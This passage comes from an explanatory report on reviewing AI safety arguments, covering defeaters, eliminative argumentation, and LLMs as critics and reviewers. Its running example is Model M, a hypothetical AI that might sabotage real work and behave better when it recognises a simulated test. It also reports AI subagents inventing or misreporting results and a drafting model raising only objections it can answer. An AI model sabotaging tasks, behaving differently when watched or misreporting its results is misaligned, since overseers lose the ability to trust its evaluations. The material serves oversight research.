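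Rushby, whose earlier papers Graydon discusses, hopes that software can take over the logical part of a review, preserving "the precious resource of expert human review" for the rest. Reviewers could also remove a premise and see which conclusions fail. Graydon replies that people can't review the informal parts in isolation, since a formal premise may look fine until they see how the argument uses it. For instance, an execution time may be correct only if nothing interrupts the task. But he credits Rushby with admitting that the benefit is a hypothesis that needs testing.

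Later work also tries to catch errors of meaning. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, propose a way to write safety arguments in predicate logic so that software can look for fallacies. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies logic programming to Assurance 2.0 cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, summarise the method, in which a language model turns the claims into a network of standard terms and a logic program checks the network for consistency. The check might catch the Desert Bank error if the terms distinguish the two kinds of bank. But it depends on the translation, so the problem with the 285 claims applies here too.

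Language models have weakened Graydon's objection about the effort of formalising but strengthened another, because a model can produce far more formal text than anyone will read. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for checking mathematical proofs, suggests a sensible limit on what to formalise. It applies Lean to individual steps and counts the result as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the original step. In a safety argument, that would mean formalising only the calculations and perhaps a long chain of conditions. For a short argument like Model M's, stating the missing premise in plain English achieves nearly as much as putting it in symbols.

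### Who should do the restating

No published study seems to compare restatements by the reviewer, the drafting model and a different model. Reviewers learn the most by restating the argument themselves, since stating a premise means understanding what it requires. This is also the slowest option. At ten minutes a step, an argument with 300 steps takes 50 hours. An expert may also supply a missing premise from memory without noticing that the draft lacks it. Graydon and Lehman still warn against handing the task over entirely, because automation can make the necessary thinking "more tempting to short-change".

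The drafting model is fast, and if it still has the evidence files it can identify which one it relied on. But it may repair the argument instead of exposing the gap. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) tests for this with published grading schemes that have holes and overlaps. If an item fits no category, or fits two, and the model picks one without mentioning the problem, it has silently repaired the scheme. The instruction tested made no difference to how often this happened, although with only 13 defects the comparison could easily have missed an effect. *CLEAR* found a different failure. One text described self-driving cars that get confused by GPS trackers and drive down stairs, but didn't properly explain how. Llama 3.1 "improved" the text without adding an explanation. That finding comes from a small manual sample and an old model. Still, a restatement doesn't help a reviewer if it fills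 a gap without flagging it or repeats the gap in better prose.

A different model, given only the draft, is useful because it can't draw on what the author meant. If it can't find the premise that connects E1 to real use, the premise probably isn't in the text. It may still fill gaps the same way as the drafting model if the two were trained on similar material. Some researchers therefore divide the work between a language model and formal logic. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), a language model proposes the missing premises, and a logical procedure tests whether the claim then follows. *ABDA-NL* (2026) goes further by using a logic engine to determine what follows and recompute it after every change. The model only translates and answers questions, and anything it contributes is marked as coming from it.

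The reviewer can easily copy that last feature without special software by instructing any model to put the original sentence beside each restated step and label every premise it added. For Model M, the list of added premises would be more useful to the board than the restatement.

One reasonable approach is for the reviewer to write out the top claim and the steps directly below it before seeing any model's version, and for a model that didn't draft the argument to restate all of it. If the two versions differ on a step, the text is ambiguous or something is missing. The drafting model can then answer questions about where its evidence came from, but any premise it adds in its answers is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

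## Searching for reasons the argument could fail

Writing out the premises and steps of a safety argument gives a reviewer a list of things to attack. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), sort defeaters into three kinds by what they attack. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

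| Kind | Attacks | Tweety | The lift brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin. | The brake failed to stop a full car in last month's drill. |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is really a bat. | Staff left the failed drops out of the log. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is a bird, but too young to fly. | The rig was dry, and the lift shaft is damp. |

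A bat can fly, so the undermining defeater ruins the argument about Tweety but leaves its conclusion true. A reviewer who finds a defeater learns that the argument fails, but not whether the system is unsafe.

Reviewers can often find rebutting defeaters in the system's history and undermining defeaters in the files behind the evidence. Finding undercutting defeaters takes more imagination, because the reviewer has to describe a situation in which every premise is true but the conclusion is false. These are probably the hardest defeaters to notice in a fluent draft, since the conclusion can be wrong even when the evidence is reported accurately.

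### Eliminative argumentation

In an ordinary safety argument, a successful test supports a claim. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein take the stricter view that a successful test raises confidence only by removing a stated reason for doubt. Under this view, which became the basis of eliminative argumentation, the writer of a safety argument has to say what each test could have ruled out. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

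The 2013 paper works through the claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. Six doubts remain about this evidence:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- Their review process may have been poor.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose an ambiguity.
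- The users may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

In the example, the argument removes the first four. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six". They stress that this is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

The count leaves out doubts that nobody thought of. An author who lists three doubts and removes them all scores 3|3, which the method calls total confidence. A more careful author who lists twelve and removes ten scores 10|12, but may have the safer system. Goodenough and colleagues do allow for missed doubts by adding the defeater "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified" to the wider claim that the keypad design doesn't cause entry errors. But an author can remove that doubt only with evidence about how thorough the search was, which the count doesn't provide.

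Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, adds that the notation has lost its original meaning. It comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who was formalising a method that Francis Bacon proposed in 1620. Cohen's example is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned to sugar on a blue card, but they might have been following its shape or smell, so von Frisch varied those too. Cohen ranked such tests by their power to expose a false hypothesis, and each test included all the earlier ones. Passing test 4 out of 6 therefore meant passing the four most important tests, but with a list of defeaters, 4 out of 6 could mean that the author removed the four least important.

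In Cohen's version, a test can raise the rank only if it introduces a new kind of circumstance. For Model M, another 400 simulated tasks of the same sort would therefore add nothing, while ten tasks of a new sort might.

Graydon warns against adding these counts together or comparing them across claims. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, he and Holloway say they know of little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Goodenough and colleagues partly agree, since they call the total "not so interesting" and care mostly about which doubts are left. A reviewer can use the list of doubts without the score. For the keypad, the list gives the developer a reason to test more typical users in more typical conditions.

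### A defeater tree for Model M

The claim in the restated argument from E1 is that Model M sabotages fewer than 1 real task in 130. The next table lists the branches of a defeater tree for that claim, with E2 and E3 as further support.

| Branch | Kind | Defeater | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Rebutting | 1. M has already sabotaged real work in an earlier trial. | A search of the trial's logs |
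| E1: 400 clean tasks | Undermining | 2. The graders missed some sabotage. | A test with planted sabotage |
| | Undermining | 3. The developer ran more than 400 tasks and left some out. | The complete task log |
| | Undercutting | 4. M can tell simulated tasks from real ones and behaves better in them. | Possibly nothing the developer has |
| | Undercutting | 5. The 400 tasks are variations on a few. | The list of tasks |
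| E2: the probe | Undermining | 6. The developer ran the probe on only 40 tasks. | The probe's logs |
| | Undercutting | 7. M can commit sabotage without the activity that the probe detects. | A trial of the probe on known sabotage |
| E3: outside testers | Undermining | 8. The testers examined an earlier version of M. | The version record |
| | Undercutting | 9. Two weeks was too short to find sabotage. | Giving the testers a model that someone has trained to commit sabotage |
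| The whole argument | Undercutting | 10. Some other reason for doubt matters, and nobody has listed it. | Evidence about the search, never complete |

The draft removes none of these defeaters, so its score is 0|10. Suppose the board sends the list to the developer, who returns the next day with the task log, the probe's logs and the version record, all in order. This removes defeaters 3, 6 and 8 and raises the score to 3|10, but the board has learned nothing about how M behaves in real research. Those three were the easiest to remove because the developer only had to look up records. Defeater 4 remains, and it alone is enough to break the step from E1 to the claim.

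### Defeaters of defeaters

A developer who answers a defeater has made a new argument, which can have defeaters of its own. Assurance 2.0 includes rules for keeping track of them. Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater that nobody has investigated a doubt, and it may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Once someone investigates, there are four possible situations:

- While the question is open, the claim under attack counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top.
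- If the defeater turns out to be right, the author has to change the argument, and perhaps the system too.
- If it turns out to be wrong, the argument stands. The defeater can stay in the file as a comment for the next reader with the same worry.
- The author may accept the doubt as a residual risk, with a written reason why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable.

A successful defeater normally removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Even if the graders missed some kinds of sabotage, M may not have committed any.

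Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with a newly installed electric light. The argument is that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. The defeater is that all three may work now but fail soon. The electrician answers that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. This refutes the defeater for the bulb but not for the switch or the wiring, so the top claim stays unsupported. The author then has to rewrite the claim to specify how long the light should keep working.

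The same thing could happen with defeater 4. Suppose the developer replies that M labelled 200 tasks as real or simulated and did no better than chance. The board answers that M might recognise a simulation but not label it as one. Until someone answers that objection, the developer's reply is unsupported, and both defeater 4 and the claim about real tasks remain open. A reviewer who read only the reply would probably treat defeater 4 as resolved.

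The search for doubts could in principle go on forever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when no further doubt seems credible, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever makes the decision. Assurance 2.0 sets a stricter standard, that no credible new information would change the judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby treat examination by defeaters as one of four ways to assess confidence, alongside logical soundness, probability and residual risks. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the software tools for Assurance 2.0, calls residual risk "our primary negative measure".

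A draft can easily hide a decisive doubt in its list of residual risks. It could disclose "Model M may behave differently in real use" as the sixth risk, after five trivial ones, without weakening its conclusion to account for that possibility. A reviewer should read that list first and ask, for each item, whether the conclusion would still hold if that item were true.

### How many defeaters language models find

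People overlook defeaters in systems they know well, and a model can produce a list in seconds. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) measured how complete such a list is, using two assurance cases for which experts had already written defeaters. One case, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covers a drone's battery. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, received one claim at a time and no information about either system.

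It fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in both cases and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 entirely. It also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone experts hadn't listed. One involved a drone having to keep dodging interference such as bird attacks, which are quite common.

The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed matter more for a safety review. It had trouble with those that challenge unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider was that the system would trigger a beam dump only if it lost a certain 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, a question missing from the model's output. Model M's draft also relies on an unstated assumption, that behaviour in simulations carries over to real use.

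The test also favours one kind of defeater. A model shown only a single claim can suggest ways the claim could be false, but it can't find faults in evidence or reasoning steps it hasn't seen. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports Graydon's objection that such work redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in reasoning. The objection is fair, because "The battery monitor is inaccurate" describes how a drone could fail, and engineers should find that in their ordinary hazard analysis whether or not anyone writes a safety argument.

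Studies of GPT-4 Turbo provide less evidence about real cases. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) asked the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Two experts rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. Despite the paper's title, the questions mostly tested knowledge of the notation. Seven asked the model to generate something, such as a sample claim with a rebutting defeater, but a model that can do this may still miss the objection to someone else's claim. The same group later used GPT-4 Turbo to generate defeaters specific to a field, such as software bugs and environmental risks, according to Rohlinger and colleagues.

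The study of AI-supported eliminative argumentation by Marsha Chechik's group at the University of Toronto came closer to real use. Practitioners in the study added about a third of the model's suggestions to their cases. Viger also reports that three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters GPT-4 generated for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where it was wrong and why it mattered. Only about 5% were beyond repair, for instance because they were incoherent or irrelevant to the system. In the user study, only people found about 23% of the defeaters and only the model found about 30%, so neither could replace the other. The practitioners found the model most useful as a check after making a first pass themselves.

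Bloomfield gave ChatGPT and Gemini Pro a report from HARDENS, a project on software for nuclear safety, and compared the defeaters they suggested. Both lists included similar core risks, such as faulty tools, compiler errors and wrong assumptions about hardware. Gemini's list also included possible flaws in the logic of the assurance case itself, while ChatGPT's included the risk that stakeholders might misunderstand the results. Neither list contained the defeater that Bloomfield considered decisive, although the models found the class it belonged to.

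This was one expert's judgement about one document, but the distinction is useful. For Model M, "the tests may not resemble real use" would be a class of defeater, and "every simulated task runs in a folder called *sim*, and M can read the folder's name" would be an instance. A developer can answer the class with a paragraph of reassurance, but to answer the instance they have to rename the folder and run the tests again. A reviewer can take each class in a model's list and search the files for instances of it.

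GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and a current model would probably find more reasons an argument could fail, including some of the unstated assumptions. It could also read the whole argument with its evidence, which would remove CoDefeater's biggest limitation. Judging a complete case, as models do in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), is a separate task with its own errors.

### Sorting the strong from the weak

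A longer list of defeaters isn't necessarily better. Bloomfield warns of "swamping" and notes in his slides that anything might be a defeater. If a model produces 200 defeaters and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes about 33 hours, and the reviewer may not reach the decisive defeater until late in the list.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the sorting. They used two human reviewers' ratings of the Toronto group's defeaters (172 by Rohlinger's count). Each reviewer had scored how well a defeater explained what was wrong, where and why, from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). The reviewers agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.02 and 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The team then trained classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, on defeaters that the reviewers had mostly agreed about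 and tested them on 92 that they had disagreed about.

The paper reports an average F1 of 0.84, but this figure apparently counts a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, either answer would count as correct. Measured against each reviewer separately, the main classifier scored only 0.43 to 0.69. It also gave the top mark in 169 of its 184 ratings for "what" and "why", so it would do little to shorten a reader's list.

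The paper also reports that the classifier mostly agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. That comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because the team had chosen the test set for the reviewers' disagreements.

This classifier rates how well someone has described a defeater. Safety reviewers need to know whether the defeater is decisive, which depends on how much of the conclusion would still hold if the defeater were true. Even a perfect version of the classifier would not measure this, because a trivial objection can be described very well.

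Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, leave that judgement to people but ask them to write it down. They drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and turned them into a one-page form with six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The answers cover the part of the argument under attack, the damage if the defeater is true, who raised it, when and where it applies, and what risk remains after any fix. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and the form makes it harder to write one that vague.

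One of their cards concerns a drone that combines radar, camera and radio data to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that using several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, however, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action too late. The card describes a partial fix, which some airframes can't use, and the remaining risk.

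Gohar and colleagues tried the form on two systems themselves and left user studies to future work, so nobody knows yet whether it helps reviewers. Filling in a card for each of 200 defeaters would also take too much time to be worthwhile. It might make more sense to complete cards only for the five or ten defeaters that would damage the argument most.

### Estimating how many are still missing

The unlisted doubt, number 10 in Model M's tree, is hard to remove, but two separate searches can give some idea of its size. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and later making a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two reviewers who search an argument independently. If the first finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m*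 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In the first safety case that Greenwell and colleagues examined, reviewer A found 15 fallacies and reviewer B found 18. B found 4 of A's 15, or about 27%. If B's 18 were also about 27% of all the fallacies, there were about 68 in total. The two reviewers found 29 between them, so they would have missed about 39.

That figure is too high, because reviewer A marked only 4 of the 15 instances of one repeated inference and the formula treats the other 11 as misses. The result depends heavily on whether repeated instances are counted separately.

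| What counts as a flaw | A found | B found | Both | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every instance, as marked | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 68 |
| Every instance, if A had marked all the repeats | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 31 |
| Each different flaw once | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48 |

The question in the last row is the most useful, but its answer depends on a single shared flaw. If one more of B's flaws had also been on A's list, the estimate would have fallen from 48 to 24. So little overlap shows only that the search was probably far from complete.

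A more general problem makes the estimate too low. The formula assumes that a flaw on A's list is no easier for B to find than any other flaw, but some flaws are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody. Suppose an argument has 100 flaws. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 45 flaws, and 32.5 are on both lists. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The reviewers have found about 58 flaws between them, so they would think they had missed four or five when they had missed about 42.

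Two language models trained on similar text probably share even more blind spots than two people do. Bloomfield tried the method, which he calls "fish-tagging", on lists of defeaters from ChatGPT and Gemini. The full lists, of about 40 defeaters, gave an estimated total of about 70, and the 20 most important gave an estimate of about 30. He calls the result "not meaningful" and gives common training data as one reason.

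His comparison also shows that it can be hard to decide when two defeaters are the same. ChatGPT's was a general warning that simplified models can hide real defects, while Gemini's was about a specific model that left out timing and hardware failures. The estimated total depends on whether such pairs count as matches. Two lists of 40 with 23 matches give an estimate of 70, but if a stricter reader accepts only 12 of those matches, the estimate rises to 133.

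The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two reviewers of Model M each list ten defeaters and share only two, the board should keep looking, provided that the reviewers read the same material and didn't divide the work. If they share nine, there may be few left to find, or the reviewers may think alike. A third reviewer with a different background would help to tell which. If that person adds several serious defeaters, the high overlap was misleading.

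### Weak objections that the draft answers itself

Listing and removing defeaters is also something a draft can do on its own behalf. Suppose the developer tells the drafting model to address likely objections, and it adds this paragraph:

> We considered whether the sample was too small, the graders were careless, or the outside testers lacked access. We found no sabotage in 400 tasks, which rules out a rate above 0.75% with 95% confidence. Two people checked every task, and the outside testers used the same tools as our own staff.

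The paragraph is polite, specific and mostly correct. It scores 3|3, but it omits the possibility that M might recognise a simulation. The first answer repeats the original mistake, because the 0.75% figure applies only to simulated tasks. A reader who sees three objections raised and answered may assume that the author also looked for the serious ones.

Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selecting defeaters so that the argument looks robust. They worry that people will concentrate on minor issues and turn the search into a compliance exercise. Defeater hacking doesn't require a dishonest author. A model that has learned to win approval may raise the objections it can answer because those make the best paragraphs. Developers also have little reason to look harder. BlackBerry QNX, whose engineers found more than twenty problems when they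 searched for doubts, concedes that such a search may not suit a company trying to get an inadequate product certified.

A reviewer can counter this by listing defeaters before reading the draft's own answers:

1. Someone else removes the objections and replies from the draft, leaving the claims, steps and evidence.
2. The reviewer lists defeaters and marks those that would sink the conclusion if they were true.
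3. The reviewer then opens the draft's list and compares the two.
4. The developer has to answer every serious defeater that the draft left out.

A reviewer who has already written down "M can tell simulated tasks from real ones" as a reason the argument for Model M could fail will notice that the new paragraph doesn't mention it. If they read the paragraph first, they may spend the next hour on sample sizes and graders instead.

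The software for Assurance 2.0 already supports the first step, since it can hide defeaters and the arguments beneath them. Bloomfield and colleagues added this feature partly for people who think evaluators should judge the finished argument independently of its developers. They quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". But evaluators may want to know which doubts the developers considered, and without that history they could waste time rediscovering old ones. Hiding the answers at first and revealing them later mostly addresses both concerns, though it makes the review longer.

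The evidence for this order is thin. Goodenough and colleagues say they generally find it illuminating to identify defeaters before deciding how to remove them. They are drawing on experience of developing arguments rather than on an experiment with reviewers reading finished ones. None of the studies of defeaters described above compared the two orders.

A planted-flaw test could use arguments that each include a few weak objections with good answers. Half the reviewers would list their own defeaters (reasons the argument could fail) before seeing those objections.

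The reviewer shouldn't use the overlap with the draft's list to estimate how many defeaters are missing. The formula assumes that each list includes everything its search found, but the model that wrote the draft may have left out the worst problems. A small overlap might then mean that the model withheld defeaters it had found, not that dozens are still to be found.

Listing objections first also works less well when the drafting model has learned from the same board's earlier reviews. Such a model can predict the objections on the reviewer's list, including the serious ones, and write a fluent answer to each. The comparison in step 3 will then find no unanswered objections, and the reviewer has to treat each answer as a small safety argument with its own premises, evidence and defeaters.

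## Using other models as reviewers

A board that treats every answer in a draft as a new argument soon has more to review than its members can read, but another model can read all of it in minutes. The board has to decide whether to use one model or several, whether the reviewer may come from the drafting model's family, whether to ask for a score or for criticisms, and whether to show the reviewer only the text or also the data and code behind it. The last two choices seem to matter most. Models are poor at judging a polished document overall, but they often find real problems in it, especially if they can open the files and have a procedure for checking the claims against them.

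### Four models review four assurance cases

The most direct test is *LLMs as Judges*. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four assurance cases that people had written in GSN, including one for a painkiller infusion pump and one for the self-driving component for which GPT-4o wrote drafts in the study by Odu and colleagues. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether the premises are enough to support the conclusions. The prompt came in three versions: a bare request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions plus a worked example. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

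The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their averages were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they rarely agreed about particular cases. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in 9 of 12 comparisons. These values exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the measure treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, and there were only four cases. Still, a board that received a 3 from one of these models would have learned almost nothing about the case.

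The written criticisms were better. A member of the team rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, averaged about 1.2 for informativeness when it had instructions and an example, but a weaker score of about 2.7 for usefulness. Every model wrote vaguer reviews when the prompt contained only the request.

Some of the models' mistakes were basic. The infusion pump case has two goals labelled G3, one about delivering too much of the drug and one about delivering too little. Gemini reported that neither had any support, although the second did. All four models overlooked some unfinished goals and duplicate labels, which a short script would find every time. They also criticised supporting documents that nobody had given them. When given step-by-step instructions, some models missed non-standard labels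 that they had caught with a bare request, so a checklist can apparently narrow a model's attention.

The team had no list of the flaws in the four cases, so nobody knows how many the models missed. Newer models would probably confuse fewer labels, but only a test with planted flaws would show whether they find more important errors.

### Fabricated papers that passed review

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested model reviewers on deliberately unsound papers. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments, inventing the results and presenting them persuasively, for instance by overstating improvements or polishing the prose. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper from its text alone, and the team averaged their scores.

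To set pass marks, the team ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. A mark of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. A looser mark of 6.67 was the lowest at which papers had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers. Papers with overstated improvements passed most often, 67% of the time at the stricter mark and 82% at the looser one. The least successful group passed 32% and 49% of the time, so at the stricter mark every group passed at least as often as the conference accepts real submissions.

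At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31–52% of the papers, depending on the group. But the concern often had no effect on the score. Of the papers that o3 flagged, it gave between 26% and 52% a passing score anyway. The o4-mini model flagged far fewer papers, and in every group it passed at least half of those it flagged.

The team then mixed 50 real papers with 50 fabricated ones and told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication.

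| | Ordinary review | Review with integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one integrity concern | 57% | 86% |
| Papers passing at the stricter mark | 28% | 44% |
| Papers passing at the looser mark | 37% | 58% |

The rise in acceptances is strange but hard to interpret, because the totals combine real and fabricated papers. It is clearer that the reviewers raised too many concerns, since they flagged 86% of the papers when only half were fabricated.

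With the integrity check, o3 labelled 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones as risky. When the team dropped the review and asked only for the label, the figures rose to 98% and 84%. The measure of discrimination used earlier for human reviewers gives almost the same result for both:

Review with integrity check: *d*′ = z(0.816) − z(0.449) ≈ 1.03

Label only: *d*′ = z(0.98) − z(0.84) ≈ 1.06

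The second instruction therefore made o3 judge every paper more harshly, but didn't make it better at telling them apart. The other two models performed close to chance under both instructions.

All three reviewer models are now old, and none had access to any data. The team didn't ask people to judge the fabricated papers, so the study doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models.

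### A serious concern has to block acceptance

Averaging scores can hide a decisive objection. If three reviewers give 8, 8 and 5, the average is 7 and the paper passes, even if the third reviewer has found that the results are invented. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. The equivalent rule for a safety argument is that any concern that would invalidate the conclusion if true blocks acceptance until someone resolves it, whatever the scores are.

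Resolving a concern means checking the evidence. If a model's review includes the objection that Model M might be able to tell simulated tasks from real ones, a named person has to record what they checked and why the objection no longer holds, or the developer has to weaken the claim. Rewording the paragraph doesn't resolve the objection, and neither does a second model's review that doesn't raise it.

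The rule takes time because models raise many false alarms. Suppose o3's rates in the integrity check also held for safety arguments, and 70% of drafts are sound, as in the earlier examples. About 12.5% of the drafts o3 didn't flag would be unsound, compared with 30% of all drafts. But people would have to investigate more than half the drafts, and most of those would be sound.

Reviewing models can also block something wrongly. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software vulnerabilities in which AI agents tried to disprove each other's findings. The agents unanimously rejected one real vulnerability, and it was kept only because a human overrode them. The person who resolves a concern therefore needs the authority to dismiss it, with a written reason.

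### Reviewers that can open the files

A reviewer who sees only text can't distinguish invented results from real ones if the invention is consistent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents run experiments and write 117 computer science papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as real ICLR submissions. Three reviewing agents that could also read the code and logs gave lower average scores, by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex.

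Access to the files may not explain the whole drop, because the second set of reviewers could have been stricter. When the researchers inspected the files themselves, they found reported results that didn't match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. If access explained the whole drop, Kimi Code's scores should probably have fallen much further than Claude Code's, although they also started lower.

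Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, made a cleaner comparison, using reviewers that all had the files and ran on GPT-5.4. They collected 96 research projects by AI agents, each with a report and its code, and established that the code contradicted the report in 28 of them. Their system, ReAgent, turns each claim in the report into a record of the method, data, settings and result, looks for the code behind the claim, and then runs the experiments. The team compared it with Codex, which had the same material and could also run code, and with an earlier auditing method that only reads code. The counts below follow from the recall and accuracy the team reports for reading the code.

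| Reviewer | Mismatched projects flagged, out of 28 | Other projects wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| Earlier auditing method | 28 | 66 |

Codex could open every file, but it flagged 68% of the mismatched projects and 69% of the others, so its flags didn't help identify mismatches. The team was testing its own system and had adapted the earlier method to a task it wasn't designed for. Still, the gap between ReAgent and Codex is large for two systems that use the same model. Much of it probably comes from ReAgent starting with an explicit list of claims, the same form a reviewer uses to restate a safety argument.

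Reading the code can catch problems that rerunning it misses. Of the 33 projects whose reported numbers were reproduced when someone reran the code, eight had code that didn't match the report. ReAgent caught seven of these eight by reading. In another example, the report credited an improvement to one statistical technique, but the code used a different one. An agent could likewise rerun Model M's 400 tasks, again count no sabotage, and miss that the grading script checks only for deleted files.

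A reviewer with permission to change files can introduce errors. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), an agent proposed disabling an entire program so that it would run without errors, which led to a wrong assessment. Zhang and colleagues prevented such errors by giving reviewers read-only access, and ReAgent may make only minor fixes, such as correcting a file path.

The reviewer also needs a way to report that it couldn't check something. In one of the projects, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. ReAgent recorded that experiment as blocked instead of treating the claim as false. Shen and colleagues had already excluded 92 of their original 188 projects because the report, code or data was missing. A review board shouldn't exclude such claims. If the developer can't supply the files, the concern stays open and the block remains.

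Even a perfect match between a report and its code doesn't show that the experiment supports the conclusion.

### Critics that help people

Models were useful critics well before they could run experiments. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

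In the more recent *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and money for computing. A supervising agent assigned work to subagents and had instructions to double-check their reports. The researchers later found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported a result, all of which the supervising agent had caught before the final draft.

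Models can therefore catch errors by other agents in the same system, at least when they have the files and are told to check. But five out of five is a small sample, and by the formula for planted flaws it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. The count would also leave out any error that both the supervising agent and the researchers missed.

In the same two projects, the agents sent their drafts to a reviewing subagent and to outside AI reviewing tools. The reviews identified many of the faults for which human experts later rejected both papers, such as hand-picked test examples. But they listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues had found too generous as well.

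A board can ask each critic for the single concern that would most damage the argument if true, and for a quote of the sentence it disputes. The developer should hand over every review it obtained, including the unfavourable ones.

The agents mostly responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. That is often right in a safety argument, but it can leave the board without an argument for the decision it has to make. If the claim about Model M is narrowed to "no sabotage in 400 simulated tasks", it may be sound, but it no longer supports letting the model do real research.

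The reviewing subagent never recommended accepting either paper in fifteen rounds of revision. The experts rejected both papers too, but this agreement doesn't show that the subagent has good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

### Several reviewers with the same blind spot

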